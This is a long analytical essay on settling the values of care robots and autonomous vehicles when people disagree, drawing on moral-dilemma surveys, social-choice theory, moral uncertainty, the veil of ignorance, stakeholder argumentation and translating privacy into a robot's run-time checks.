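Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's answer options. Two options used the word "kill", while the third was to treat lives "equally", which sounds better than killing people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had worded the third option less favourably in another study, and for half the questions the share of people choosing it was 16 to 27 percentage points lower.

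Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each factor after making their decisions. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Most slider settings matched the original results. Visitors still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people who crossed legally, and the midpoint was the most common setting for the weak preferences. Social status was the only clear exception, as visitors had tended to save high-status people in the scenarios but set the slider to equal treatment. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's decisions, which may have pulled some answers towards the original results.

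Part of the trouble is that "equally" doesn't specify what a car should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) replace it with impartiality, which only rules out certain reasons for a decision. A car that ignores gender still needs a rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between victims. They offered 102 people these rules as the third option. Staying on course was the most popular, at 76%, followed by choosing at random at 67% and alternating at 61%.

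In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77.3% of participants wanted equal treatment of young and old. This fell to 61.1% with the less flattering wording, and to 41.2% when Paulo and colleagues spelled out what the car would do. In the 2025 study, 89.5% still wanted equal treatment regardless of gender. The samples differed and the last one was small, but the results suggest that people firmly reject choosing by gender, while they are divided about age and their answers depend on the wording.

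### From a survey to a standard

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Awad described the original purpose of the Moral Machine experiment as purely descriptive, but that other researchers have since treated its data as a test of whether a machine acts morally. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) compares the preferences of 52 models with those of humans. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures alignment as the distance between a model's nine preferences and the human averages. By that measure, a model that ignored social status would score worse for lacking a preference that visitors to the experiment rejected when they could answer with a slider.

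Other recent work suggests that studies of dramatic dilemmas exaggerate how much people disagree about what machines should do. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries about ordinary traffic, where a driverless car shifts risk from one road user to another by moving slightly within its lane. Participants had strikingly similar views across cultures on how the car should distribute the risk. A care robot's daily decisions are more like these small adjustments than like choosing whom to kill.

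People's answers also depend on what they are asked. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants about sacrificing one person to save five. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone off a bridge. Both also rated themselves less likely to make the sacrifice than others were to find it morally acceptable. A designer who asks people what they would do may therefore get a different rule from one who asks what is acceptable.

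*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which people preferred to leave decisions in driving dilemmas to human drivers rather than to the machine. Neither of the Moral Machine's two answers allowed for this view.

### The same values, opposite verdicts

People in different cultures may share much of their moral vocabulary even when they disagree about particular cases. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people in many countries to rate how important various values were to them, and analysed which ratings went together. His theory describes a set of values that people recognise around the world, and how those values support or oppose one another. Power and achievement, for example, tend to conflict with benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare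 of other people. Tzeng and Dignum consider the theory a good starting point for designers, though they acknowledge that it may overstate how universal values are.

People who recognise the same values can rank them differently, and even people who rank them identically can disagree. In Tzeng and Dignum's example, two people appeal to the same value, but one defends a polluting factory because it brings the community jobs, and the other opposes it because pollution harms the community. The woman and her daughter might both put benevolence first, yet the daughter may think a caring family keeps an eye on its oldest member, while her mother thinks a caring family trusts her.

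A ranking of values also doesn't specify how much of one value to give up for another. Suppose both women rank health above privacy. They would agree that the robot should call an ambulance if she collapsed, even if that let strangers into her bedroom. But the ranking doesn't settle whether a tiny risk to her health justifies a nightly report on her habits. To decide that, they would have to agree on how much privacy a given amount of health is worth, which they may never have considered before the robot arrived.

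### What people expect of a care robot

Studies of refused medicine are much closer to the woman's case. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about a story in which a robot nurse medicates an unwilling patient by force. The residents mostly reacted with aversion and fear. Many focused so much on the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When the interviewer asked about a human nurse, some thought force would be worse from someone who knew what she was doing. Others said they could at least ask a person for her reasons.

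The researchers then ran four experiments with 2,150 people in total. In the story, a patient refuses medicine, a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to make sure the patient takes it, and the nurse either uses force or disobeys. Participants approved more of nurses who respected the refusal, and they judged force more harshly when a robot used it. In the first experiment, they rated human and robot nurses equally when the nurse respected the refusal. The overall findings held when the researchers varied how competent the nurse was, whether the patient later died, and whether a machine had given the order. However, the medicine in the story was useful but not essential, so participants had an easy reason to condemn force.

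These results do not reflect a general dislike of machines that make decisions. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) describes research on rescues at sea in which people disapproved of a robot that saved two drunk people who had caused the accident instead of one innocent victim, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. By contrast, *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) cites several studies in which people wanted drivers and driverless cars to make similar choices. A designer therefore can't assume that a rule people accept for nurses will or won't suit a robot.

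Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, tested a version of the case without force. Their 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read about a human or robot carer who explained the medicine's benefits or the risks of going without it, then either accepted the patient's refusal or put the patient's health first. Participants again found it more acceptable to respect the refusal, but they rated the carer who did so as warmer yet less competent and less trustworthy. The researchers recruited through social networks and acquaintances, so the exact ratings could differ elsewhere. Still, a care robot that treats the woman in the way most people approve of might lose some of their trust by doing so.

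People's judgments also depend on the circumstances. In a survey that Laakasuo and colleagues summarise, people generally rejected a care robot's violations of autonomy, but their answers varied with what the robot did, such as repeating a request or giving medicine by force, and with how ill the patient was, such as having mild vision loss or acute schizophrenia. A Robohub poll with 325 responses asked whether a robot should bring junk food to a stroke patient whose doctor had told him to eat healthily, and posed a similar question about an alcoholic. People's answers depended significantly on who owned the robot. This is a disagreement about who decides, and the woman's daughter would have a stake in it because she pays for her mother's robot.

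It is less certain whether the robot may report to the daughter, because neither Laakasuo nor Soares and their colleagues asked about telling relatives. Graham (2018), in *Personal robots are coming into your home*, asks whether a companion robot should tell parents what a child has confided, but opinions about one family relationship may not carry over to another. Someone could reasonably say yes for a six-year-old and no for an 82-year-old.

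### What surveys can contribute to a design

Surveys can help designers decide which behaviour to fix in advance and which to leave adjustable. Vanderelst and Willems, who surveyed people about health-related privacy and care robots, reasoned that if people broadly agreed, designers could build in the agreed behaviour, but that if answers varied widely, users might need to adjust their robots substantially before using them. On the present evidence, a maker could reasonably build in a ban on forcing medicine on a clear-headed patient who refuses it. Reporting to relatives seems better left adjustable, although someone must then decide whether the patient or the relative controls the setting.

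Makers can also learn from surveys what behaviour the public will not tolerate and which details change people's minds. If ownership matters to respondents, for instance, designers know to ask about it before they install a robot that one person pays for and another lives with. Good surveys would describe the robot's actual behaviour, as Paulo and colleagues did, and let people reject every option.

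Inferring that a choice is right because it is popular would be the naturalistic fallacy again. An average also doesn't show what a particular owner wants from her robot. If 59% of people would save the child and 41% would ignore age, those figures alone don't determine whether the majority should decide, the minority should have a veto, or each owner should choose.

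## Ways to settle on values when people disagree

Gabriel advises designers not to wait for a true moral theory that they could build into the care robot instead of choosing between majority rule, vetoes and personal settings. He thinks it very unlikely that any current theory captures the whole truth, since the main Western candidates all have implausible implications in some cases or leave too much undecided. Even a designer who found the true theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building the theory into a robot would impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel therefore wants people to look for a fair way to choose principles.

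A fair process still depends on moral judgement. Fairness is itself a value, and Gabriel starts from the premise that people are free and equal, which someone who thinks patients should defer to their doctors may not fully accept. A fair process can also endorse something terrible, and Gabriel warns against tying machines too closely to present-day morality because people in the past accepted serious injustices. But the robot has to do something when the 82-year-old woman pushes her tablets away. Its decision is easier to defend to her, her daughter and the nurse if they all had a part in it than if a designer made it alone.

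### A vote that goes round in circles

Suppose that after a refusal the robot can leave the woman alone (L), remind her later (R) or notify the nurse (N).

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | L | R | N |
| Daughter | R | N | L |
| Nurse | N | L | R |

The nurse puts reminders last because she thinks they annoy patients without giving her any information.

The woman and the nurse prefer L to R, so L beats R by two votes to one. The woman and her daughter prefer R to N, so R beats N by the same margin. But the daughter and the nurse prefer N to L, so N beats L. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. Whatever the robot does, two of the three people would rather it did something else. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century.

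The family could force a result by voting in two rounds, but whichever option they held back until the second round would win. For example, if L faced R first, L would win and then lose to N. The woman could also vote tactically for R in the first round. R would then beat L and go on to beat N, and she would avoid the outcome she likes least. A robot that learned from her vote would wrongly conclude that she prefers reminders to being left alone.

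Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help either, because every option gets three. Small changes to the list of options can also alter the result of this method, the Borda count. Suppose the robot's maker adds the option of notifying the nurse by letter, which everyone ranks just below notifying her by text. A first choice now earns three points, a second choice two and a third choice one. Notifying her by text wins with 6, ahead of R with 5 and L with 4, although everyone still ranks the original options as before. Adding a near-duplicate of R instead would have made R win, and the same is true of L.

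Developers of AI models often hold a similar vote without intending to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a program learns scores that predict their choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under ideal conditions, with unlimited data, these scores rank the answers in the same order as a Borda count. The method therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, and critics complain that this rewards blandness. If developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, the top answer is the one that wins the most pairwise contests, as under the Copeland rule. In the tablets case, this would produce another three-way tie.

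Near-duplicates are a particular problem here because a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. If most of the candidate replies to a refusal were the same reminder in different words, their number alone could affect the scores. Halpern and colleagues also object that developers usually treat disagreement as noise around a single correct answer. The nurse and the woman, for example, are not both guessing at one correct answer.

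### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that better voting rules cannot remove this difficulty entirely. His theorem concerns any procedure that turns several people's rankings into one consistent group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four conditions for such a procedure:

- *Unrestricted domain*: it works for any coherent rankings that people might have.
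- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no procedure meets all of these conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails because it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, but it violates independence, as the letter to the nurse showed.

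Designers therefore have to relax at least one condition. Unrestricted domain is usually the easiest to relax, because designers choose which questions to ask. Suppose the options L, R and N lie on a line from least to most interference. If each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it, preferences are *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority voting then gives a consistent result. The nurse's preferences break this pattern because her favourite is at one end and she ranks the middle option last. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that with a cycle like this one, no other order of the options would make everyone's preferences single-peaked.

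The designer can ask a different question, such as how many days of refusals the robot should allow before it notifies the nurse. The woman might say 14, the nurse 5 and the daughter 1. If each of them prefers numbers closer to her own, 5 would win a majority vote against any other number. But this question leaves out reminders, and cycles can return if people vote on waiting times and reminders together.

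Relaxing non-dictatorship may sometimes be right, although it sounds worse. The woman's preference should always decide whether she swallows a tablet. A simple majority vote would let her daughter and the nurse overrule her about her own body, which is a more serious objection to voting here than the cycle.

People may also answer a different question from the one the designer cares about. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine that most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. This does not establish what those users would say if they also considered the law and the stories' authors. The daughter could similarly want a call about every missed dose and still believe that care robots should keep patients' secrets, so her vote depends on whether she is asked what she wants or what care robots should do.

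### Weighing moral views by probability

The designer can also combine moral views instead of people's votes. Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral view is correct, and philosophers usually represent it by giving each view a probability. Suppose the designer gives a probability of 0.6 to a view that puts autonomy first and 0.4 to one that puts welfare first. The designer scores every option under each view, multiplies each score by that view's probability, and adds the results for each option.

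| | L | R | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy view (0.6) | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Welfare view (0.4) | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Weighted total | 6 | 7 | 4 |

The robot reminds her, although neither view ranks reminders first. This is an advantage of the method, because the designer avoids an option that would be terrible if the less likely view were correct.

But the result depends on the scales the designer chose. If every welfare score is multiplied by five, L, R and N score 0, 35 and 50 on the welfare view. Their order and the proportions of the gaps between them stay the same, yet N now wins with 20, against 18.2 for R and 6 for L. The winner changes once the multiplier passes 3.5.

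Neither view determines the right multiplier, because a welfare score of 10 and an autonomy score of 10 have no common unit. To set the multiplier, the designer would have to know how bad it is to override someone, on the autonomy view, compared with how bad it is to let her health suffer, on the welfare view. The designer can rank the options under each view without making that comparison.

One remedy is to give every view the same range, say 0 to 10, as in the table. But this assumes that the stakes are equally high on both views, which is implausible for a single missed dose. Another is to follow the most probable view, in which case the robot leaves the woman alone. This avoids comparing scales, but the result depends on how the designer counts views. If the designer splits the autonomy view into two versions with a probability of 0.3 each, the welfare view becomes the most probable and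 the robot notifies the nurse.

A similar problem arises when designers combine the preferences of different people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that each person and the machine satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and that the machine prefers an option whenever everyone does. The machine must then maximise a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

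Here U₁(x) measures how good outcome x is for the first person, and w₁ is that person's weight. The theorem does not fix the weights. Harsanyi gave a separate argument for making them equal, but equal weights still require a common scale for comparing what is good for different people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are easy. For example, one person's severe illness should count for more than another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. But they say such comparisons need a moral justification, which the mathematics does not supply. People also cannot rank some options even for themselves. The woman may be unable to say whether a healthier year with nightly reports is better than a freer one without them.

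The probabilities need justification too. The 0.6 is the designer's confidence, not the share of people in a survey who favour autonomy. Still, the designer has to write these assumptions down to do the calculation, so the nurse can see them and object.

### Principles that people accept for different reasons

People can accept the same rule without agreeing on a moral theory or on how probable it is. The political philosopher John Rawls used the term *overlapping consensus* for agreement on principles among people who endorse them for different reasons. Gabriel proposes looking for such principles for AI.

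In the tablets case, all three people might agree that the robot must never give a clear-headed adult medicine she has refused. The woman would say it is her body, and the nurse would cite her professional duties. The daughter might fear that her mother would throw the robot out if she found a tablet in her jam. The robot can follow the rule without anyone deciding whose reason is best. However, L, R and N all comply with the rule, so it excludes force and trickery but doesn't settle what the robot should do.

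Gabriel considers human rights a promising basis for global consensus. Some people support these rights because they hold life sacred, and others because they see the rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid harm, so they give little guidance about what a machine should do. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support in practice. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so people would have to work out what they require of a machine in somebody's flat. For the robot in the woman's flat, her privacy is a reason to keep quiet and her health is a reason to tell the nurse.

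People can also agree on a word but not on what it means. Gabriel warns that people who all endorse "fairness" may have different things in mind, much as the woman and her daughter may disagree about what a caring family does.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Rawls also proposed a thought experiment to stop people from choosing principles that suit themselves. They choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides their place in society. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* lists things they do not know, including their own and everyone else's status, race, gender, wealth, abilities and psychological dispositions. Rawls predicted that they would choose principles that favour the worst-off, whereas Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the overall benefit.

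Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game in a group of four, and players could earn a bonus. The other three players were bots, though in most studies the participant believed they were people. Some fields had far more trees than others, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest. The participant chose whether the assistant would help the players in the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the best ones. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others found out afterwards.

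| Study | What was different | Participants | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off behind the veil, compared with participants who knew their field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | Real-time game with avatars | 891 | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | Participants knew that the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 times as high |
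| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant difference |

The researchers then randomly assigned participants a new field and asked them to choose again. The most revealing answers came from people whose original principle would now put them at a disadvantage. In the second study, among those who had originally chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of people who had chosen from behind the veil made the same choice again, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, only about 30% repeated their choice in either condition. But the extra round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by sticking to a principle.

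Participants behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices. One wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." In the first study, mentions of fairness explained 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil does more than make people cautious about their own prospects. This is probably right, but the 51.2% figure overstates the case, because participants explained their choices after the harvest, and fairness is an obvious justification for having helped the worst-off. In the fourth study, participants behind the veil still favoured the worst-off more often, although they knew that the other three players were bots. With no other people to be fair to, some may have been guarding against getting a poor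 field themselves.

The fifth study suggests that the veil works better when people can think about a principle stated in words. The wording alone cannot explain the earlier results, because participants who knew their field had read the same descriptions. But the fifth study was small and could have missed a modest effect.

All the studies measured benefits in trees, so everyone could see who was worst off. The tablets case has no such common measure. The woman's health is at risk if the robot says nothing, but she loses privacy if it reports on her. Under the rule "help the worst-off", the robot should help her, but the rule doesn't specify how. People behind a veil of ignorance might well agree on a single reminder, since any of them could turn out to be a patient who had only wanted to finish watching the news. They could still disagree about what the robot should do after ten refusals.

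Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing more than two principles, people from other cultures, and cases where one group member owns the AI. The ownership case matters most for the care robot, because the daughter pays for it. People behind the veil might decide that paying for a robot should not give someone extra say, but the tree game did not test this.

### Letting stakeholders' rules argue

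*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes giving each stakeholder a separate voice, whereas the veil hides who people are. The proposal is named after the cricket who advises Pinocchio. Each stakeholder writes down rules and the values behind them before anyone uses the machine, because nobody can consult them all about every decision. The machine's software then builds arguments from the rules and works out which arguments defeat others.

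In their example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, tell the parents or also call the police:

- The parents' rules imply that the home should tell them and leave the police out of it.
- The law's rules imply that it should call the police.
- The manufacturer's rules protect customers' privacy unless the law requires a report.
- The teenager argues that medical use would not be illegal.

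The home has observed that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the teenager's argument. This leaves two internally consistent sets of arguments, one for calling the police and one against. The software chooses between them by comparing the values behind each set, using an order of importance with legality at the top. One method of comparison favors calling the police, while another ranks neither set above the other. Liao and colleagues assumed both the order and the methods of comparison, so the stakeholders did not settle the most important question.

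Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) developed a fuller version in *The Jiminy Advisor*. They doubted that anyone would buy a device that reported its user's every offence. Their version follows three steps when no option satisfies everyone's rules, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the same sequence. The care robot could apply the steps as follows.

1. *It compares the stakeholders' arguments.* The daughter's argument for a reminder is that her mother may have forgotten her tablets. But her mother has just pushed them away, so she knows about them, and the argument fails.
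2. *It combines their rules.* The woman's rule is that the robot should leave her alone unless she is in danger. The nurse's rules define danger as five missed doses in a fortnight. Together, these imply that the robot should leave her alone tonight, a conclusion that neither set of rules supports by itself.
3. *It decides whose rules take priority.* Suppose the woman changes her rule to "leave me alone, whatever happens". After the fifth missed dose, her rules and the nurse's conflict, and the robot needs a further rule about which of them prevails in medical matters.

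The second step is the most useful, because people who disagree often know different things. The nurse knows which refusals are dangerous, and the woman knows what she can put up with. Decisions made this way can also be explained by naming the argument that won and the objections that failed. The daughter might still dislike the result, but she could see which of her assumptions was wrong.

The weakness is in the third step, because whoever writes the rule of priority decides the hardest cases. The method can also end in a tie. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a stakeholder who submits rules last, after reading everyone else's, may gain an unfair advantage. The stakeholders also have to predict which situations will be morally sensitive. Few 82-year-olds will want to write rules for their own refusals, so someone else, perhaps the daughter, would probably write them.

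### Settings that each user chooses

A maker could avoid having to settle most of these disagreements by letting each owner choose the robot's values from a menu, so that people with different views on how to live could each have a robot that suits them. After a refusal, the robot would leave the owner alone, remind her or notify her nurse, depending on what she had chosen. Liao and colleagues suggest that users could rank the values themselves if a machine cannot do much damage.

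The usual objection is that other people bear the effects. Liao and colleagues illustrate it with driverless cars. As pedestrians, people would prefer cars that sacrifice one passenger to save several people on the road, but they would not want to buy such a car. If every buyer could choose, most cars would probably protect their passengers, and pedestrians would bear the risk without having a say in the choice.

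Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant may serve its user's interests and values as long as it does not harm or endanger anyone else. Where a machine has little effect on other people, they see no great loss in everyone running one by their own values. The Duck of Minerva essay illustrates such limits with an assistant that fetches medicine from a pharmacy, which should pay and wait its turn even if stealing the medicine would be quicker.

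By this standard, the woman may choose to be left alone. Her daughter will worry, but worry is not the kind of harm that would entitle her to reports on her mother's medicine. The answer might be different if the tablets treated an infectious disease. The woman cannot, however, choose a setting that leaves refused tablets on the table, because her grandchild could swallow them.

This standard leaves open who counts as the user. The daughter pays for the robot and will probably set it up, so she may be the only person who sees the menu. If nobody changes the settings, the robot follows the maker's defaults. A menu is a good way to respect the woman's values only if she uses it.

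### Norms for the robot's role

Gabriel ultimately wants a machine to do what it morally ought to do, according to principles that people have chosen fairly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to put such an abstract goal into practice. They propose the narrower goal of giving each system norms that suit its role. For example, a driverless car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

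They argue that developers already do this without saying so. People who compare a chatbot's answers are usually judging which is more helpful or less harmful, not reporting what they personally want. Helpfulness and harmlessness are standards for an assistant. On this account, the machine should follow such standards and treat preferences as evidence about them. A good assistant would also admit uncertainty about what a person values, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and refuse to harm others.

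Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a system's stakeholders to negotiate its norms, and favour norms that the developers can justify to each stakeholder on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This standard allows some stakeholders more say than others. A group with a special claim might get a veto, and people who face the greatest harm might get more weight, partly because they often know more about that harm. For the care robot, this would give patients a stronger voice than relatives.

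A robot in the role of a good carer could record the missed dose for the nurse's next visit, with the woman's knowledge, and otherwise keep it confidential. A vote could not have produced this combination because it was not on the ballot. The norms also simplify the robot's task, since it doesn't have to estimate how much weight to give each person's preferences.

However, people can disagree about a robot's role as much as about its values. The daughter may think she bought a monitor, while her mother sees a helper and the nurse sees clinical equipment, and each role has different norms. Existing norms may also be bad, for example if most carers hid tablets in jam. A robot also can't simply adopt a nurse's norms, because people judge some actions more harshly when a robot performs them.

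Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people can't agree, designers could use norms that people *would* agree to. They also suggest that people should find it easier to agree on norms than on a common scale for everyone's preferences. That is convincing, given the trouble with the moral scales. Relying on hypothetical agreement is riskier, because somebody, probably the designer, has to guess what the woman and her daughter would have agreed to.

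*Positive Alignment* (2026) also supports role-based norms. It recommends that the documents governing AI models set out and justify the standards for each model's role, based on fair deliberation among stakeholders. The same requirement makes sense for a robot's constitution, but it assumes someone has the authority to organise the deliberation.

### Who is entitled to run the procedure

Someone has to write the ballot, set the scales or choose the default settings, and each of these choices can decide the outcome. Tzeng and Dignum argue that combining people's values is a moral and political problem as well as a technical one, and ask who should make the decisions. For now, the robot's maker usually makes them, because it writes the software.

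Scholars disagree about whether Rawls's theory applies to such a company. He intended his principles of justice for the main institutions of society. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports that some scholars include only institutions with the legal power to coerce people, which would exclude private firms. Others would judge an institution by how profoundly it affects people's lives. A company with robots in thousands of bedrooms might qualify under that test, though one that sells vacuum cleaners probably would not.

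Liao and colleagues expected certification authorities to specify the relevant values and priorities when they approve a machine for sale. Gabriel thinks powerful systems may need democratic endorsement, because a vote can give principles an authority that good arguments alone cannot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a system which exercises power over people needs legitimate standards as well as fair ones, and they call for democratic bodies with authority over AI. Neither democratic proposal implies a national vote on individual decisions, such as those about one woman's tablets.

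Dividing the decisions makes more sense. Lawmakers and health regulators could set the rules on consent and confidentiality after hearing from patients, relatives and carers. The nurse could decide how many missed doses are dangerous, because she is trained to judge the risk. Within those limits, the woman could choose how the robot responds when she refuses. Her daughter could decide whether to keep paying, but payment would not entitle her to her mother's medical information. The maker would have to build the robot to follow these decisions and publish its default settings.

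This division assumes that the woman remains clear-headed. If she becomes too confused to make her own decisions, someone else will have to make them for her, and her daughter and the nurse may disagree about who. She should have the chance to name that person when the robot arrives, while she can still decide for herself.

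## Turning a chosen value into robot behaviour, and testing it

Suppose the 82-year-old woman has decided that the care robot must respect her privacy in the bedroom. Before the robot can act on this, engineers have to turn "privacy" into conditions that its software can check as it moves around the flat. Each step of that work can lose part of what she meant.

### From privacy to a check on the camera

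The philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes such work as building a *value hierarchy*, with values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. A norm states what the machine should or shouldn't do, and a requirement is precise enough for an engineer to build and test. In van de Poel's henhouse example, the value of animal welfare leads to the norm that hens need enough living space, which leads to the requirement of a minimum floor area per hen.

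The care robot's hierarchy could look like this, with a check at the bottom that runs while the robot is working:

- *Value:* the woman's privacy.
- *Norm:* no images from the bedroom without her consent.
- *Requirement:* the camera stays off whenever any part of the bedroom would be in view, unless she has agreed within the past hour.
- *Run-time check:* before the camera switches on, a program compares the robot's position and direction with a map of the flat and looks up her last answer. If she hasn't agreed, the camera stays off and the program logs the attempt.

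Each item serves the one above it but also adds something that the one above doesn't contain. An engineer chose to make consent last an hour, which doesn't follow from the norm, and the woman might prefer ten minutes or a whole night. The same value also supports norms unrelated to cameras, such as not telling her daughter about missed doses.

A robot can meet the requirement and still break the norm. A mirror in the hall might show her bed to a camera that is pointing away from the bedroom, and a microphone could reveal just as much without taking any images. An engineer who discovers the mirror needs to know what the requirement was for in order to fix it. In *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues therefore want designers to keep every formal requirement traceable to the value behind it. Their example is a very similar robot, a companion for an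 elderly person that should respect her privacy and freedom of choice while following her doctor's care plan. Programmers often settle conflicts between such aims without saying so, for example through the order in which a file lists the robot's possible plans, where the nurse would never find the decision.

Dignum and colleagues add that designers can sometimes arrange the surroundings so that the robot never faces the dilemma. Keeping the bedroom door shut would protect the woman's privacy without any software, but then the robot could not reach her if she fell.

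IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out a process for this work. A company studies how people will use its product, asks stakeholders which values are at stake, and ranks those values. It then translates them into requirements and designs the product to reduce the risk of failing to meet them, keeping records as it goes. The standard leaves the choice of values to the company and its stakeholders. A company could complete every step and still end up with a norm the woman dislikes, but she could at least find out from the records who proposed it and why.

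One of the easiest ways to protect privacy is to collect less data. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, advises designers to leave out identifying details unless the robot specifically needs them. For example, a sensor that detects only warmth might be enough to tell whether someone is in bed.

### A weight or a limit

The designer must also decide what happens when privacy gets in the way of the robot's task. One option is to give privacy a weight and let the robot trade it against the task:

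maximise E[R] − λE[C]

Here R is the reward for the task, C is the cost to privacy, E means the average that the robot expects, and λ is the weight. The other option is to treat privacy as a limit:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The robot now does the task as well as it can without letting the expected cost exceed d.

Suppose the woman isn't in the living room at eight. The robot can call to her from the hall, or it can open the bedroom door and take a picture. The second option makes it more likely to find her and deliver the tablets. One picture without consent has a privacy penalty of 1, and the designer sets λ at 4.

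| | Call from the hall | Take a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy cost | 0 | 1 |
| Task reward on an ordinary evening | 6 | 9 |
| Total after subtracting the weighted cost | 6 | 5 |
| Task reward when the tablets matter twice as much | 12 | 18 |
| Total after subtracting the weighted cost | 12 | 14 |

Whether the designer uses the weight or a limit of d = 0, the robot calls from the hall on an ordinary evening. If the doctor prescribes a more important medicine and the rewards double, the weighted robot takes the picture, while the robot with the limit still calls from the hall. The designer could stop the weighted robot from taking the picture by raising λ above 6, but would have to raise it again whenever the rewards changed.

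Limits suit values that a person does not want others to trade away on her behalf. Kim and colleagues' autonomy test is such a limit, since it rules out hiding tablets in jam whatever the benefits. But a strict limit can be harmful. If the woman has fallen in the bedroom and can't answer, a robot with d = 0 will go on calling from the hall. A better norm would include an exception she has approved beforehand, such as taking one picture if she hasn't replied for ten minutes.

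The formula also limits only the *average* cost. With d = 0.1, the robot earns the most reward by taking a picture on one such evening in ten. If she is in the bedroom every evening, that is about three pictures a month, which breaks her rule of "no images without consent". If the maker calculates the average across ten homes, the robots could photograph one woman every night and stay within the limit by never photographing the other nine. When a norm applies to every occasion, the robot therefore needs to check it each time, as in the hierarchy above.

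### Which part of the robot can enforce which value

Where engineers put that check matters because current robots combine several kinds of software. Many humanoids use one AI model to plan a task and another to turn the plan into motor commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots*. Parada (2026) announced Google's latest version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November, and it keeps this division. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a reasoning model that talks to people and works out the steps, and a vision-language-action model that carries them out.

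A conventional safety controller, which engineers program for a particular robot body, sits beneath both. Google DeepMind (2025) lists its established jobs as avoiding collisions, limiting the force of contact and keeping a moving robot stable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends using an action model with both of the other layers.

| Layer | Values it can help to enforce | Main weakness |
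|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | Consent, confidentiality, semantic safety | It may misread a situation or fail to apply a rule |
| Vision-language-action model | Gentle handling, carrying a full glass upright | It contains no written rules that anyone can inspect |
| Safety controller | Freedom from bumps, crushing and falls | It cannot distinguish a tablet from a sweet |

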